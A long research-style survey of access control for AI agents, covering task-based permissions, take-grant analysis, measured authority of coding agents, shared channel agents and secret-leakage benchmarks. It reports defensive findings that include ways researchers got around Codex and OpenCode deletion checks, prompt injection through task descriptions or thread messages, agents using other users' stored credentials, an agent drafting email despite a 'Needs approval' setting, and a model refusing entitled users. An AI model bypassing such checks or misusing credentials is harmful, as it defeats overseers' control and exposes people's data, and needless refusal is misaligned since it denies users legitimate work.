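Silverlock suggests using records of past runs to revise the templates. The software proposes removing a permission that has gone unused in many successful runs, or adding one if refusals keep causing legitimate work to fail. A person decides whether to approve each change, because an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine. Approved changes apply only to future runs.

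A template can become too broad, just as a role can. A company could write one called "help the finance team" that included every permission the team has. An agent using it would never exceed its task, but it would have as much access as the shared accounts that task-based access is supposed to replace. Setting access by task limits it only if somebody keeps the tasks narrow.

### Work whose needs emerge along the way

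Some work has no clear limits at the start. Noyan describes an agent that investigates a fault in a live system. At first the agent seems to need only the fault report, but after reading the report it needs the source code, and then permission to run the code to reproduce the fault. A classifier given only the original request must either grant too little access or grant everything the agent might need. Noyan replies that even open-ended work can usually be done without some permissions, such as permission to post messages while debugging.

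A deeper problem, according to Zhou and Zhang, is that the permissions a task needs depend on how the agent chooses to do it. An agent that prepares a report by sending records to a hosted service may need every permission in that plan, even if it could produce an equally good report locally without them. A task therefore has no single minimum set of permissions. Zhou and Zhang recommend that an agent first look for an adequate plan that fits its existing access, and ask for more only if it finds none.

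They also propose authorising work in stages. An agent asked why revenue fell in March could start with permission to read the revenue figures and the source code. It would find the pricing error and stop. Deploying the correction would be a second task, which Chloe could start because she is allowed to deploy code. This would take longer, but someone entitled to make the change would have decided to make it.

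Under Cloudflare's formula, though, Ana couldn't start even the first stage, because she isn't allowed to read source code. The company would have to run the investigation with the authority of another person or a service allowed to read both. It would then have to decide, as under the second view, whether Ana may see what the agent finds.

### When a model chooses the permissions

Templates don't suit requests that nobody has anticipated, so some designs have software choose the permissions for each request. *CAPMAS* (2026), which describes a system for passing access tokens called macaroons between agents, calls deriving a perfectly minimal set of permissions from any possible request intractable, because no finite list of permissions can reflect everything people might ask for. The system instead searches for the permissions that best match the request.

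Anyone who can alter the task description may be able to trick the software into granting too much access. Noyan's classifier never reads the agent's reasoning, so a compromised agent cannot argue for more access. But the classifier would be vulnerable to manipulation if the description came from an email or a shared document. At worst, it could grant all the access the department's ceiling allows, except the forbidden combinations. This limit is reassuring because many companies already give agents a whole role's access for every task.

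When Noyan removed the classifier and applied the forbidden combinations to whole department ceilings, they cut the risk-weighted access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never needed both permissions in the pair. Noyan suggests refusing only when an agent that has used one permission tries to use the other, much as the Chinese Wall does, but hasn't tested this.

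Wrong refusals give an attacker nothing, so Noyan prefers them to wrong grants for high-risk permissions. But they do delay work. If 23% of tasks lack a permission, a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day would have 230 that fail or need attention. Silverlock also notes that people who manage permissions may grant too much to avoid support tickets, so a system that refuses too often could end up with broad templates.

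An agent could also learn to limit its own access. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a model that was only told to use least privilege behaved safely in 689 of 1,020 test runs. After training, it behaved safely in all 1,020, although the training included none of these types of task. The researchers picked the most stable of three trained versions. Success in tests also doesn't prevent an agent from overreaching, as an enforced limit would. But enforced limits would be less disruptive if the agent rarely asked for too much access.

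In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 systems that let individual users' permissions govern an agent. Not all of these systems set access by task, but the survey looked for three qualities that a task-based system would also need: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. No system fully achieved all three. Of the 12 that spared users work, five enforced their rules without relying on a model's judgement and two defined their rules precisely, but none did both. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

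Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most either asked for approval often or left the decision to a model that users could barely control. Claude's chatbot once created an email draft without asking, although the user had chosen "Needs approval" for that tool. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no way to set permissions for its remote browser, and it used that browser to open Gmail, although ordinary ChatGPT needed permission to do so.

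## Whether anyone can work out what an agent is able to do

All three views rely on lists of permissions, whether the requester's, the agent's or the task's. If an agent can do something the lists leave out, none of them will detect it.

Suppose the company lets an agent edit the source code but not deploy it. Every hour, a deployment bot installs any changes on the live machines. The agent can therefore change the live software by editing a file and waiting. If that software can read the revenue figures, the agent can add code that sends them elsewhere. The agent's record still shows a single permission, to edit code. A task-based limit would not prevent this, because a template for correcting a typo would have to include that permission.

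### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. A program's permissions cover what it may do directly to the things it has access to. Its authority, called effective authority in this report, covers every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. In one example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies, he has the authority to read the file even though he lacks permission. His authority depends partly on permissions, because Alice must be allowed to read the file and to talk to Bob. It also depends on Alice's behaviour, because she could keep the contents to herself.

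The deployment bot is in Alice's position. Even a complete list of everyone's permissions would show only that the agent might be able to deploy code. Whether it can depends on what the bot does with the code it reads. Miller and Shapiro note that the principle of least privilege could refer to either permission or authority, and that the difference is enormous. The agent has only the permission it needs to edit code, but far more authority than that task requires.

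An analyst can still set an outer limit on an agent's authority by assuming that every program will do the worst its permissions allow. If no chain of permitted interactions leads from the agent to the live machines under that assumption, the analyst can reliably conclude that the agent cannot change them. If there is a chain, the agent might be able to, and the analyst can then look at how some of the programs behave. For example, if the bot installs only changes that Chloe has approved, and nobody else can record her approval, the agent cannot deploy anything without her.

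This method suits AI agents because it can establish the limits of what an agent can do without predicting what the language model will do. The analyst assumes the agent may do anything it can, and relies only on the behaviour of ordinary programs like the bot.

The drawback is that the answer may be "maybe" for almost everything. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that can copy a file. With one, the user types two file names, so the program must be able to open any file the user might name. With the other, the user's command line opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs no other access. Agents usually work like the first command, because they need access to whatever might be relevant.

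### A question that no procedure can always answer

Permissions also change. An agent that lacks a permission today may get it tomorrow from another program that is allowed to grant it. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) examines whether a procedure could predict this.

A table can represent permissions, with a row for each person or program and a column for each thing they might have rights over. Rules determine how the table may change. For example, a rule might let a file's owner give anyone the right to read it. Each rule checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or removes people, programs and files. The safety question is whether any sequence of these changes could put a particular right in a cell that lacked it. The analyst first excludes anyone trusted not to pass the right on, because including them would usually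 make the answer trivially yes.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer this question for every table and every set of rules. The proof works like this:

1. Take any Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.
2. Represent each square of the tape by a program in the table, and the symbol on it by a right which that program has over itself.
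3. Write rules that change these rights exactly as the machine would change its tape, and create a new program whenever the machine needs more tape.
4. Choose the rules so that one particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state.
5. A procedure that could always predict whether the right will appear could also predict whether any machine will reach its final state. Mathematicians had already proved that no procedure can do this.

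The proof assumes the table can grow without limit, which no real computer allows. If the table's size is capped, the question can be answered in principle, but Harrison and colleagues showed that answering it is still very hard and probably takes exponential time in the worst cases.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman did find a procedure for systems in which each rule makes only one change, but they considered such systems unrealistic. Even creating a file takes two changes, one to create it and one to record its owner. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the proof of how hard this special case is, but the general result doesn't depend on that proof.

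Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the 1976 result as meaning that nobody can ever decide whether a system is safe. Harrison and colleagues explicitly rejected that reading. They compared the problem to checking whether the grammar of a programming language is ambiguous. No procedure can do this for every grammar, but people can prove that particular grammars are unambiguous.

### Rules that allow an answer

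Researchers developed the take-grant model in response to this result. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) describes people, programs and files as points in a diagram, and rights as arrows between them. A "take" arrow lets its holder copy any right the target has, and a "grant" arrow lets its holder give the target any right the holder has. The only other changes people and programs can make to the diagram are creating new points and removing rights.

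For this model, *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a procedure whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the diagram. When every point is a person or program that can act, the procedure checks whether someone already has the right to deploy and whether a chain of take and grant arrows connects Ana to that person. If so, Ana can obtain the right. The arrows can point either way, because two parties who cooperate can pass rights in both directions.

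Suppose Chloe can deploy code and has a grant arrow to an agent, while Ana has a take arrow to the same agent. Chloe can grant the agent the right to deploy, and Ana can then take it. Neither arrow is specific to deployment, and nothing connects Ana directly to Chloe, but a program could find the chain by following the arrows.

The test assumes that everyone cooperates, so it gives the worst case. Snyder also worked out how many participants must act for a right to move. In this example it takes two, Ana and Chloe. He showed when someone can steal a right, meaning get it without any original holder handing it over. Ana can't steal Chloe's right, because nobody has a take arrow to Chloe.

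An agent can also reveal information without passing on any rights. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* adds rules about reading and writing to cover this. If a program can read the salary file and write somewhere Ana can see, she can learn the salaries through it, even though her permissions never change. Agents pass on information this way whenever they answer a question, so an analysis that followed only rights would miss much of what Ana can learn through one.

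According to Bishop, other restrictions can make the safety question answerable too. One combination requires attenuation, which means no new program has more rights than its creator, and bans types of program that can create each other in a circle. Not every restriction is enough by itself. Banning deletion, for example, leaves the question undecidable unless each rule also checks for only one right.

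These models are simpler than real systems. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a Purdue University doctoral thesis, extended the take-grant model and used it to look for security weaknesses in an existing system. It concluded that the model can find such weaknesses with the right extensions.

### What the theorem means for "ungovernable"

The 1976 theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every possible set of rules. A company needs an answer only for its own rules, and it can choose rules that allow one, so the theorem does not prove that agents are ungovernable. If programs can hand out permissions under arbitrary conditions, the company may end up with a system that nobody can analyse. The analysis is much easier if its agents can't hand out permissions at all, or can pass on only part of what they have.

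*Overlaying Governance* argues that nobody can fix the boundary of the system when designing it, because agents can discover new tools and other agents while they work. This makes methods that assume a known set of states impractical.

Bishop notes that the take-grant test stays fast even with no limit on how many new objects people create, so growth alone isn't the problem. The problem arises when an agent connects to something outside the diagram, such as an external service, because the company's records won't show what that service can do or whose commands it accepts. In the systems Miller and Shapiro favour, access can come only from existing access, so two parts with no connection between them can never become connected. A company could get close to this by blocking every tool it hasn't approved and repeating the analysis whenever it approves one. Its agents would be less flexible and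 so less useful, but it would know roughly what they can reach.

An analysis of the rules is also unreliable if the software doesn't follow them. Bishop distinguishes a safe model from a secure system, which must also implement the model correctly, so someone has to examine the actual products.

### Measuring what coding agents can do

In September 2026, Chen, Jing and colleagues worked out in *AuthorityLens* what three coding agents were able to do: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Anomaly's OpenCode. These agents edit files and run commands on a developer's computer.

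The researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the project, rather than permissions. The largest groups concern files and content (146 outcomes), the environments in which programs run (107) and software development (99). The rest concern networks and services, identity and access, data systems, and business records. Only the result matters, not how the agent achieves it, so a deployment counts only if the running application changes.

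For each outcome, they looked for the minimal groups that could produce it, meaning groups whose members can produce the outcome together but not if any one of them drops out. If an agent can pay an invoice by itself, it is a minimal group of one. If Ben has to approve the payment, the minimal group is the agent and Ben. Adding Chloe would not make another minimal group, because the other two don't need her.

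The researchers calculated three measures from these groups:

- System Authority is the share of the listed outcomes that at least one group can produce.
- Authority Separation is the average size of the smallest group, counting only outcomes that are possible.
- Principal Authority measures how much one participant can do. For each outcome, the participant scores 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal group it belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. The measure is the average over all 599 outcomes.

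They read the source code of specific versions of each product and carried out the operations in test environments with made-up data and credentials. They supplied the reviewers' approvals themselves. The table covers all 13 configurations and combines those with identical results.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes | One participant is enough | Two needed | Three needed | Average needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
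| Codex, user or AI reviewer approves (two modes) | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build and Plan (two modes) | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.86 |
| Gemini, Default with AI review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.84 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit with AI review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.67 |
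| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Gemini, Yolo with AI review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.99 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini, Plan with AI review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.95 |

In Codex, Full Access mode added only two outcomes, changing a password and activating a group membership, both within a session that was already open. But it raised the share of possible outcomes that the assistant could achieve alone from 53% to 100%. In the other two modes, 279 outcomes needed approval from the user or from an AI reviewer called the Guardian.

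Full Access may still make a significant difference to safety. The count of 597 treats the user as part of the system, so it includes everything the user could approve. By refusing every request, a user could block 279 outcomes without Full Access but none with it. Full Access also reaches every outcome on the list, so the list can't show what else it makes possible.

OpenCode's Plan mode made no difference on any of the measures. It blocks the agent's ordinary tool for editing files, but the agent can still change files by running shell commands or by passing work to other agents that have the same shell access. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76. A company that chose a planning mode to keep an agent from changing things would get very different protection from the two products.

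Other labels were also misleading. OpenCode's Explore agent is meant for looking through code, but it could produce all 537 outcomes alone. The Guardian, which has a read-only profile, could produce 134 alone. Most of these involved only reading, but 27 changed something. One of the 27 undid unsaved changes to a database through a connection that was already open.

### When another agent adds a check

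Principal Authority shows whether an extra agent acts as a check or just as another agent with the same power. When the user approves requests in Codex, the main assistant can produce 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so its score is

(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764.

If the assistant starts another, the new one also scores 0.764, and the first one's score doesn't fall. Chen and colleagues call this replication, because there are now more agents that can do the same things independently. Adding an AI reviewer can lower an assistant's score. In Gemini's Yolo mode, which seldom asks the user to confirm anything, it cut the score from 0.916 to 0.468, because almost every outcome then needed both the assistant and the reviewer.

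A check on requests helps only if the agent can't get around it. Codex looks for certain deletion commands and either sends them to a reviewer or rejects them, but the researchers found ways to issue the same commands that it did not catch. The agent could then delete files inside the project folder without review, though Codex's sandbox still blocked deletions outside the folder unless they were approved. OpenCode's check on files outside the project had a similar weakness, and because OpenCode has no sandbox around shell commands, the agent could delete those files without approval. The researchers reported these findings privately to OpenAI and OpenCode on September 25, 2026.

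The deployment example calls for the same kind of limit. If the bot refused changes that Chloe hadn't approved, the agent couldn't deploy them, whatever method it tried. Blocking only the agent's deploy command wouldn't help, because the bot would still install every change.

The results apply only to the versions the researchers examined, the outcomes they listed and the conditions they set, including the programs and credentials on the machine. The researchers may also have missed ways of producing an outcome. If so, the agents can do more than the table shows, and some outcomes need fewer participants. The measures give every outcome equal weight, regardless of how much harm it could do, and don't account for how likely an agent is to attempt it.

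The measures also count a reviewer who approves everything as a full participant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people accept most of the permission requests they see. The measures could therefore greatly overstate the protection gained by moving from one participant to two.

### Narrow agents that are powerful together

Chen and colleagues examined one product at a time, but a company may have many agents that affect one another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* defines an agent's effective autonomy as everything that it, or any agent it can influence, can do. One agent can influence another if it writes something that the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. In the theory, messages count as influence in both directions, because even a reply could contain a prompt injection.

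Not every such link counts. The theory arranges the company's resources in a tree of divisions and departments, and scores how far apart two resources are in the tree and how sensitive they are. A link counts only if its score reaches a threshold that the company sets. The company's agents then have to meet three conditions:

1. No agent's effective autonomy may span resources further apart than a set limit.
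2. The company must have explicitly allowed every link that counts.
3. No agents may form a dangerous combination, for example where one can approve access for another that it also influences.

In the paper's worked example, one agent can make wire transfers and write to a queue that authorises the signing of new software. A second agent reads that queue and can open the software's release manifest. Each agent's effective autonomy has a span of about 0.22, well within the limit of 0.5, but the pair fails the third condition because the first agent can both influence the second and authorise its access. In another pair that fails, one agent requests a release and writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding whether to allow it, so the first agent can influence the decision even though it can't approve its own request.

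An ordinary computer can easily run this analysis. For 100 agents with 50 permitted actions each, scoring the links would take at most about 25 million comparisons. The analysis avoids the difficulty in the 1976 theorem because it examines one fixed set of permissions and doesn't try to predict how they will change. The company has to repeat it whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change, and has to supply an accurate account of who can approve what.

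The theory's only test is this invented example, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise in a real company. It also ignores the order of events, and its distance measure treats reading a file the same as deleting it.

The threshold can also exclude real routes. Suppose the company's coding agent writes only to the source code, the deployment bot reads only from it, and the two exchange no messages. The theory scores their link by the distance between what one writes and what the other reads, which is zero here because both are the source code. Any threshold above zero would exclude the link, and the analysis would miss that the agent can deploy code through the bot. The paper leaves interactions at a shared resource to ordinary access controls, but here those controls record only that the agent may edit code and the bot may deploy it. A threshold of zero would include the link,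 along with every other link in the company, and someone would have to review them all.

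## Whose permissions count when several people share an agent

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* gives the example of a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The agent works with the chief's permissions, which include reading salaries. Because everyone in the channel sees its answers, it can disclose salaries to people who have no access to them. OAuth was built for programs that act for one person, and in October 2025 no popular protocol supported an agent that serves several people.

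Okta, which sells identity software, gives an example in which a junior analyst asks a shared agent about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent opens the budget spreadsheets and the executive salary schedules, then posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's pay to the whole channel. Every check passes because the software checks only whether the finance chief may read those files, not who will read the answer.

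### Four rules for one channel

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a channel with the company's agent. Ana may read revenue and add suppliers, Ben may read revenue and approve payments, and Chloe may read source code and deploy it. The company could give the agent the permissions of whoever is asking, every permission that anyone present has (the union), only the permissions that everyone present has (the shared set), or a fixed set that an administrator grants to the channel. In the table, Ana is asking, and the administrator has granted the channel access to revenue and source code.

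| Rule | Ana and Ben present | Chloe joins |
|---|---|---|
| Requester's permissions | Read revenue, add suppliers | Read revenue, add suppliers |
| Union | Read revenue, add suppliers, approve payments | All five permissions |
| Shared set | Read revenue | Nothing |
| Channel's own grant | Read revenue, read source code | Read revenue, read source code |

Checking the requester's permissions would have stopped the junior analyst, but the finance chief could still have asked the same question and exposed the answer to the channel. Likewise, if Ana asks for last month's revenue, Chloe reads it too. The agent also can't investigate why revenue fell in March, because no one may read both the figures and the code.

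Under the union, the agent can do any work that someone present could do, but everyone gets everyone else's access. Ana can add a supplier and have the agent pay it, though the company forbids any one person to do both. Inviting Chloe makes this worse, because Ana and Ben can then deploy code.

The shared set prevents both problems, because the agent uses only access that everyone present already has. But the agent can then use only revenue for Ana and Ben, and nothing once Chloe joins, as happens when a channel is scoped to its least-privileged member. The rule also doesn't stop someone who joins next week from scrolling back to what the agent posted before they arrived.

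If the agent uses permissions granted to the channel itself, as Claude Tag does in channels, it can investigate the fall in revenue. Chloe then learns the revenue figures, and Ana and Ben learn what is in the code. This is a leak unless someone entitled to share the information meant every member of the channel to have it. Ana can't add a supplier through the agent, even though she is allowed to add one herself.

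### Fetching and telling

The shared set is so restrictive partly because it applies the same test to taking an action and to seeing the result. Ana needs permission to add a supplier, but Ben doesn't need that permission to see that she has added one. In *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent*, Girouard therefore separates the decision to fetch information from the decision to disclose it. The agent would fetch revenue figures with Ana's permissions, then check whether everyone in the channel may see them. If Chloe may not, the agent would send them to Ana in a private message.

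Girouard works for Keycard, a company that sells access control for agents. Keycard's demonstration agent gets a short-lived credential for the requester each time it reads from a connected system, but it has no complete check on the audience. As of August 2026, Girouard had not seen any vendor demonstrate an audience check that kept working as people joined and left a channel.

Okta would work out which permissions everyone present shares before the agent fetches anything. This is safer in one respect, because a model cannot reveal a salary it never received. Okta says the technology to do this already exists, which is plausible for the calculation itself if one system has accurate permissions for everyone present. But Ana would get no revenue figures while Chloe was in the channel, even privately, and the calculation doesn't restrict information the agent already has from earlier conversations.

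Another problem with using the requester's permissions is that the instructions may come from someone else. Keycard's agent reads up to 200 earlier messages in a thread before it answers, and anyone in the channel could have written them. If Ben's message contains an instruction and Ana asks the next question, the agent may follow Ben's instruction using Ana's permissions.

The software should also check the permissions of whoever approves an action. Girouard describes a colleague who clicked a button in a channel to approve deleting a record. The software checked the colleague's permissions and refused. Without that check, any member of the channel could have approved the deletion, and requiring approval would have protected very little.

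### How stored answers carry access

An agent often saves its work so that it doesn't have to repeat it. In a shared agent, this can undo a check that worked properly the first time:

1. Ana asks why revenue fell, and the agent reads the figures with her permissions.
2. It saves the answer, or a summary of the conversation.
3. The next day, Chloe asks something similar.
4. The agent finds the saved text and answers from it. It never contacts the revenue database, so the database has no chance to refuse.

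Silverlock calls reusing an answer in this way an authorisation bug, however much time it saves. The bug can occur without a language model making any decision. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes caches that look up saved entries without regard to the user, so two people share an entry and one receives the other's data.

Shared memory can even give an agent other users' credentials. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory built from 763 past logins by 99 simulated users. When an agent searched it for help with a task, the top five notes included another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps the task required. The agents rarely used one. In 60 runs, a DeepSeek model used another user's credential three times when the notes were worded as facts about the current user, and never when they were worded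 as records of past sessions.

The researchers then made the mistake easier by replacing the user's own credential for one app with another person's valid credential, worded as if it were the user's. Each of seven models used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 runs. In another version of the test, an agent bought earbuds with a stranger's saved card and passed all nine of the task's official checks.

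In 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the notes named the owner, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 runs to one. Much of the misuse returned when the notes recorded the wrong owner, so the name has to come from a reliable login record. According to So and colleagues, the wording is a second layer of protection behind access control. In their test, only separate stores for each user stopped the search from returning other people's credentials.

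### Failures of the model and failures of the rules

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine replacing the model with a program that follows the access rules perfectly. If the leak would still happen, the rules are at fault. The finance chief's agent would still leak, because no rule covers the audience. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service whose rules were also at fault. An agent could fetch another group's record if it had the record's identifier, because the service checked only that both groups belonged to the same customer.

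Other leaks depend on what the model decides. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, gave 26 models a secret, such as the contents of a salary database, and a list of the people allowed to see it. Simulated users then asked for it over as many as ten rounds. Some were entitled to it, and others tried false claims of authorisation, pressure or role-play. The privacy score measures how well a model avoided telling the wrong people, and the utility score how well it served the right ones. These five models show the range:

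| Model | Privacy (out of 100) | Utility (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.2 kept the secret partly by refusing to share it with people who were entitled to it. Privacy also tended to weaken as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a short test would have made it look much safer than it was.

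Sharing an agent changes how a model behaves, but not always for the worse, so the number of people involved may not fully explain these failures. When Yang and colleagues reran the conversations for four models with only one person speaking, all four served authorised people better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also leaked less, but the other three leaked more. GPT-5.2's privacy score fell from 100 to 68.1, perhaps because legitimate users in the shared conversations had reminded it of the policy.

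In this benchmark each user gets a separate reply, so it tests whether a model can apply the requester's permissions, but not whether the model notices who else can read a shared reply.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of who reads the answer, although each of its agents serves only one user. In its 125 simulated office tasks, an agent searches its user's emails, meetings and files, then writes to somebody else. A typical task included four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not receive. The nine models tested disclosed at least one sensitive item in between 15.8% and 50.9% of tasks. The highest share of sensitive items disclosed by any model was 26.7%.

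The model with the fewest violations, DeepSeek-R1, shared only 53% of what recipients needed. GPT-5 shared 93% but committed violations in 28% of tasks. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information cut its violations to 21% of tasks, but it shared only 81% of what was needed. These are failures of judgement, since the user could legitimately read everything and no rule told the agent what each recipient was allowed to see. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones.

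Newer models still have trouble. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 265 workplace scenarios that specified who could see each fact. Each person had a separate agent that started with only that person's information. Even so, 10% to 34% of the facts a person should not have seen reached that person's agent in at least one of three runs. Depending on the model and how the agents communicated, 80% to 100% of runs either broke a privacy rule or failed to collect a fact the task needed.

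Separate agents also performed worse. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 83% of tasks correctly as a single agent with everyone's information, and 71% when each person had their own agent.

Memory made the agents better informed but spread information further. When agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had both private and shared memory, the share of hidden facts that reached the wrong person's agent or its memory rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. Part of this is a failure of the rules, which let every agent read the shared store, and the rest is due to what the model wrote there.

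### Moving the check outside the model

If models cannot reliably keep a secret, ordinary software can check their answers. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) tests this on four models, using the access control test by Yang and colleagues. The system looks up each user's permissions, gives each user a separate copy of the model with its own conversation, and searches every reply for the secret. If the secret appears and the user isn't entitled to it, the software sends a refusal instead.

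All four models then had perfect privacy scores in every setting. They also became better at serving authorised users. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 60% to 99%, and the rate for GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest model, rose from 26% to 59%. The final check never blocked an authorised reply, so the improvement came from the earlier steps, such as telling each copy of the model whether its user was entitled to the secret.

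The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the software blocks exactly what the benchmark measures. The software searches for an exact list of secret phrases, ignoring capitalisation, and the benchmark counts a leak only when one of those phrases appears. If the secret were a salary of "$125,000", the software could miss a reply that put it at "a little over ten thousand a month", and the benchmark could fail to count it as a leak. The copies serving unauthorised users evidently still had access to the secret, because the DeepSeek copies leaked it in 6.8% of cases before the final check. Withholding the secret from those copies would be safer.

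### Labelling information with its readers

A more general fix is to label everything the agent reads with the permissions under which it was obtained. Silverlock proposes comparing these labels with the current requester's permissions both before information reaches the model and before the agent returns an answer. Saved answers would have labels too, so Chloe's question would no longer retrieve what the agent had learned for Ana.

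The simplest label is a list of permitted readers. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how such labels combine. If L(x) is the set of people who may read x, and the agent makes an answer from x and y, then

L(answer) = L(x) ∩ L(y).

The agent may send the answer to a group only if every member is in L(answer). Revenue figures have the label {Ana, Ben}, so the agent may post them when only those two are in the group, but not after Chloe joins. This is more flexible than limiting the whole agent to the shared set, because the agent can still send the figures to Ana privately and discuss the code with Chloe.

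Source code has the label {Chloe}. An explanation of the fall in March revenue that draws on both the figures and the code has the label {Ana, Ben} ∩ {Chloe}, which is empty, so the agent may find the explanation but can't tell anyone. Someone entitled to share the figures or the code would first have to decide that the explanation reveals little enough to release. Labels only show where that decision is needed.

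The label is most likely to get lost inside the model. A language model reads text from many sources and produces new text that doesn't show which source each sentence came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem and says the only safe assumption for now is that an answer carries the labels of everything the model read. Under that assumption, a long conversation can become useless. Once the agent reads one file of source code, it can't tell Ana or Ben anything, even about revenue, until it starts again without that file.

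Several designs try to limit this. *SPA* (2026) keeps each item separate across requests, with its own label, and removes only the forbidden items when it displays an answer. That works if the model hasn't already blended the items into one paragraph. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a second model call to compare a proposed answer with the protected records. This could catch the rounded salary that a search for exact phrases would miss, but the protection again depends on a model's judgement.

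Labels can also be missing or out of date. Many tools return data without a label showing who may read it, and *APPA* (2026) withholds such data if it can't establish one. If a saved summary lists Ben as a reader and he then moves to another job, the list will be wrong unless the software checks his access again. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), research on shared memory seldom tests whether withdrawing someone's access works.

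Cloudflare judged in August 2026 that nobody could yet confidently build the whole chain. Silverlock wrote that existing standards can record who is acting for whom, but that none carries permissions for each item through retrieval, the model, saved answers and delivery. Work published since then has improved parts of the chain, as the experiments with named owners did, but has not completed it. In November, *Who Remembers What?* (2026) described a memory system whose entries can be for one user or for all users, but not for a team. A secret shared by Ana and Ben would have to be stored for only one of them or for everyone, including Chloe.

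Until that changes, Silverlock suggests either keeping each person's work separate or limiting the agent to what everyone is allowed to see, though it acknowledges that both make a shared agent much less useful. If each person's work were kept separate, the agent could show Ana the revenue figures and Chloe the code. But neither would learn from it why revenue fell until someone with the right to share the figures or the code agreed to share them.

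## Whether one agent may do what rules divide between people

Ana and Ben's company lets no one both add suppliers and approve payments. Whether an agent may do both depends on the company's reason for this rule and on whether that reason also applies to software.

### Why companies divide a task

Accountants used separation of duty long before computers existed. The usual account of it in computer security comes from Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper comparing commercial and military security. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) summarises the reasoning. A company's records should match the world, for example by listing only suppliers that exist. Software usually cannot check this directly, but dividing the work between people checks it indirectly.

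If Ana invents a supplier, she still needs Ben to pay it. He may notice that nobody has heard of the firm, and if she asks him to join in, he can refuse or report her. The fraud takes two dishonest people instead of one, and an honest mistake has to get past both of them. This works only if Ben decides for himself whether to pay, rather than signing whatever Ana gives him.

### Holding two permissions and using both

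A company can forbid anyone to hold both permissions, or forbid anyone to use both on the same item. Nash and Poland illustrate the difference with invoices. Under fixed roles, clerks record invoices, purchasing officers check them against the goods and the agreed price, and supervisors authorise payment. Real offices seldom divide the work this strictly. A purchasing officer with time to spare records invoices when there is a backlog, and a supervisor may check a complicated one. But no officer checks an invoice they recorded, and no supervisor authorises payment of one they checked.

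Nash and Poland's rule allows a person to carry out a step on an item, such as an invoice, if they are authorized to do that kind of step and have done no other step on that item. Software can enforce this by recording who did each step. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, similarly bars reviewers from approving a version they wrote themselves.

If the rules ban holding both permissions, the company's agent breaks them as soon as an administrator connects the second tool. The per-item rule would let the agent hold both, as a supervisor can, provided it never approved a payment to a supplier it had added. It would then have no more access than the rules allow a person. The company would still need to link its supplier and payment records.

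People are also more likely to evade rules that are too strict. Nash and Poland warn that staff will borrow passwords if the rules stop the work, as they might at lunchtime when only one authorised person is in the office. They would let a second person redo the earlier step and take responsibility for it, so that the first person can do the later one. Staff could evade the rule even more easily by using an agent with both permissions.

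### One agent working for Ana and Ben

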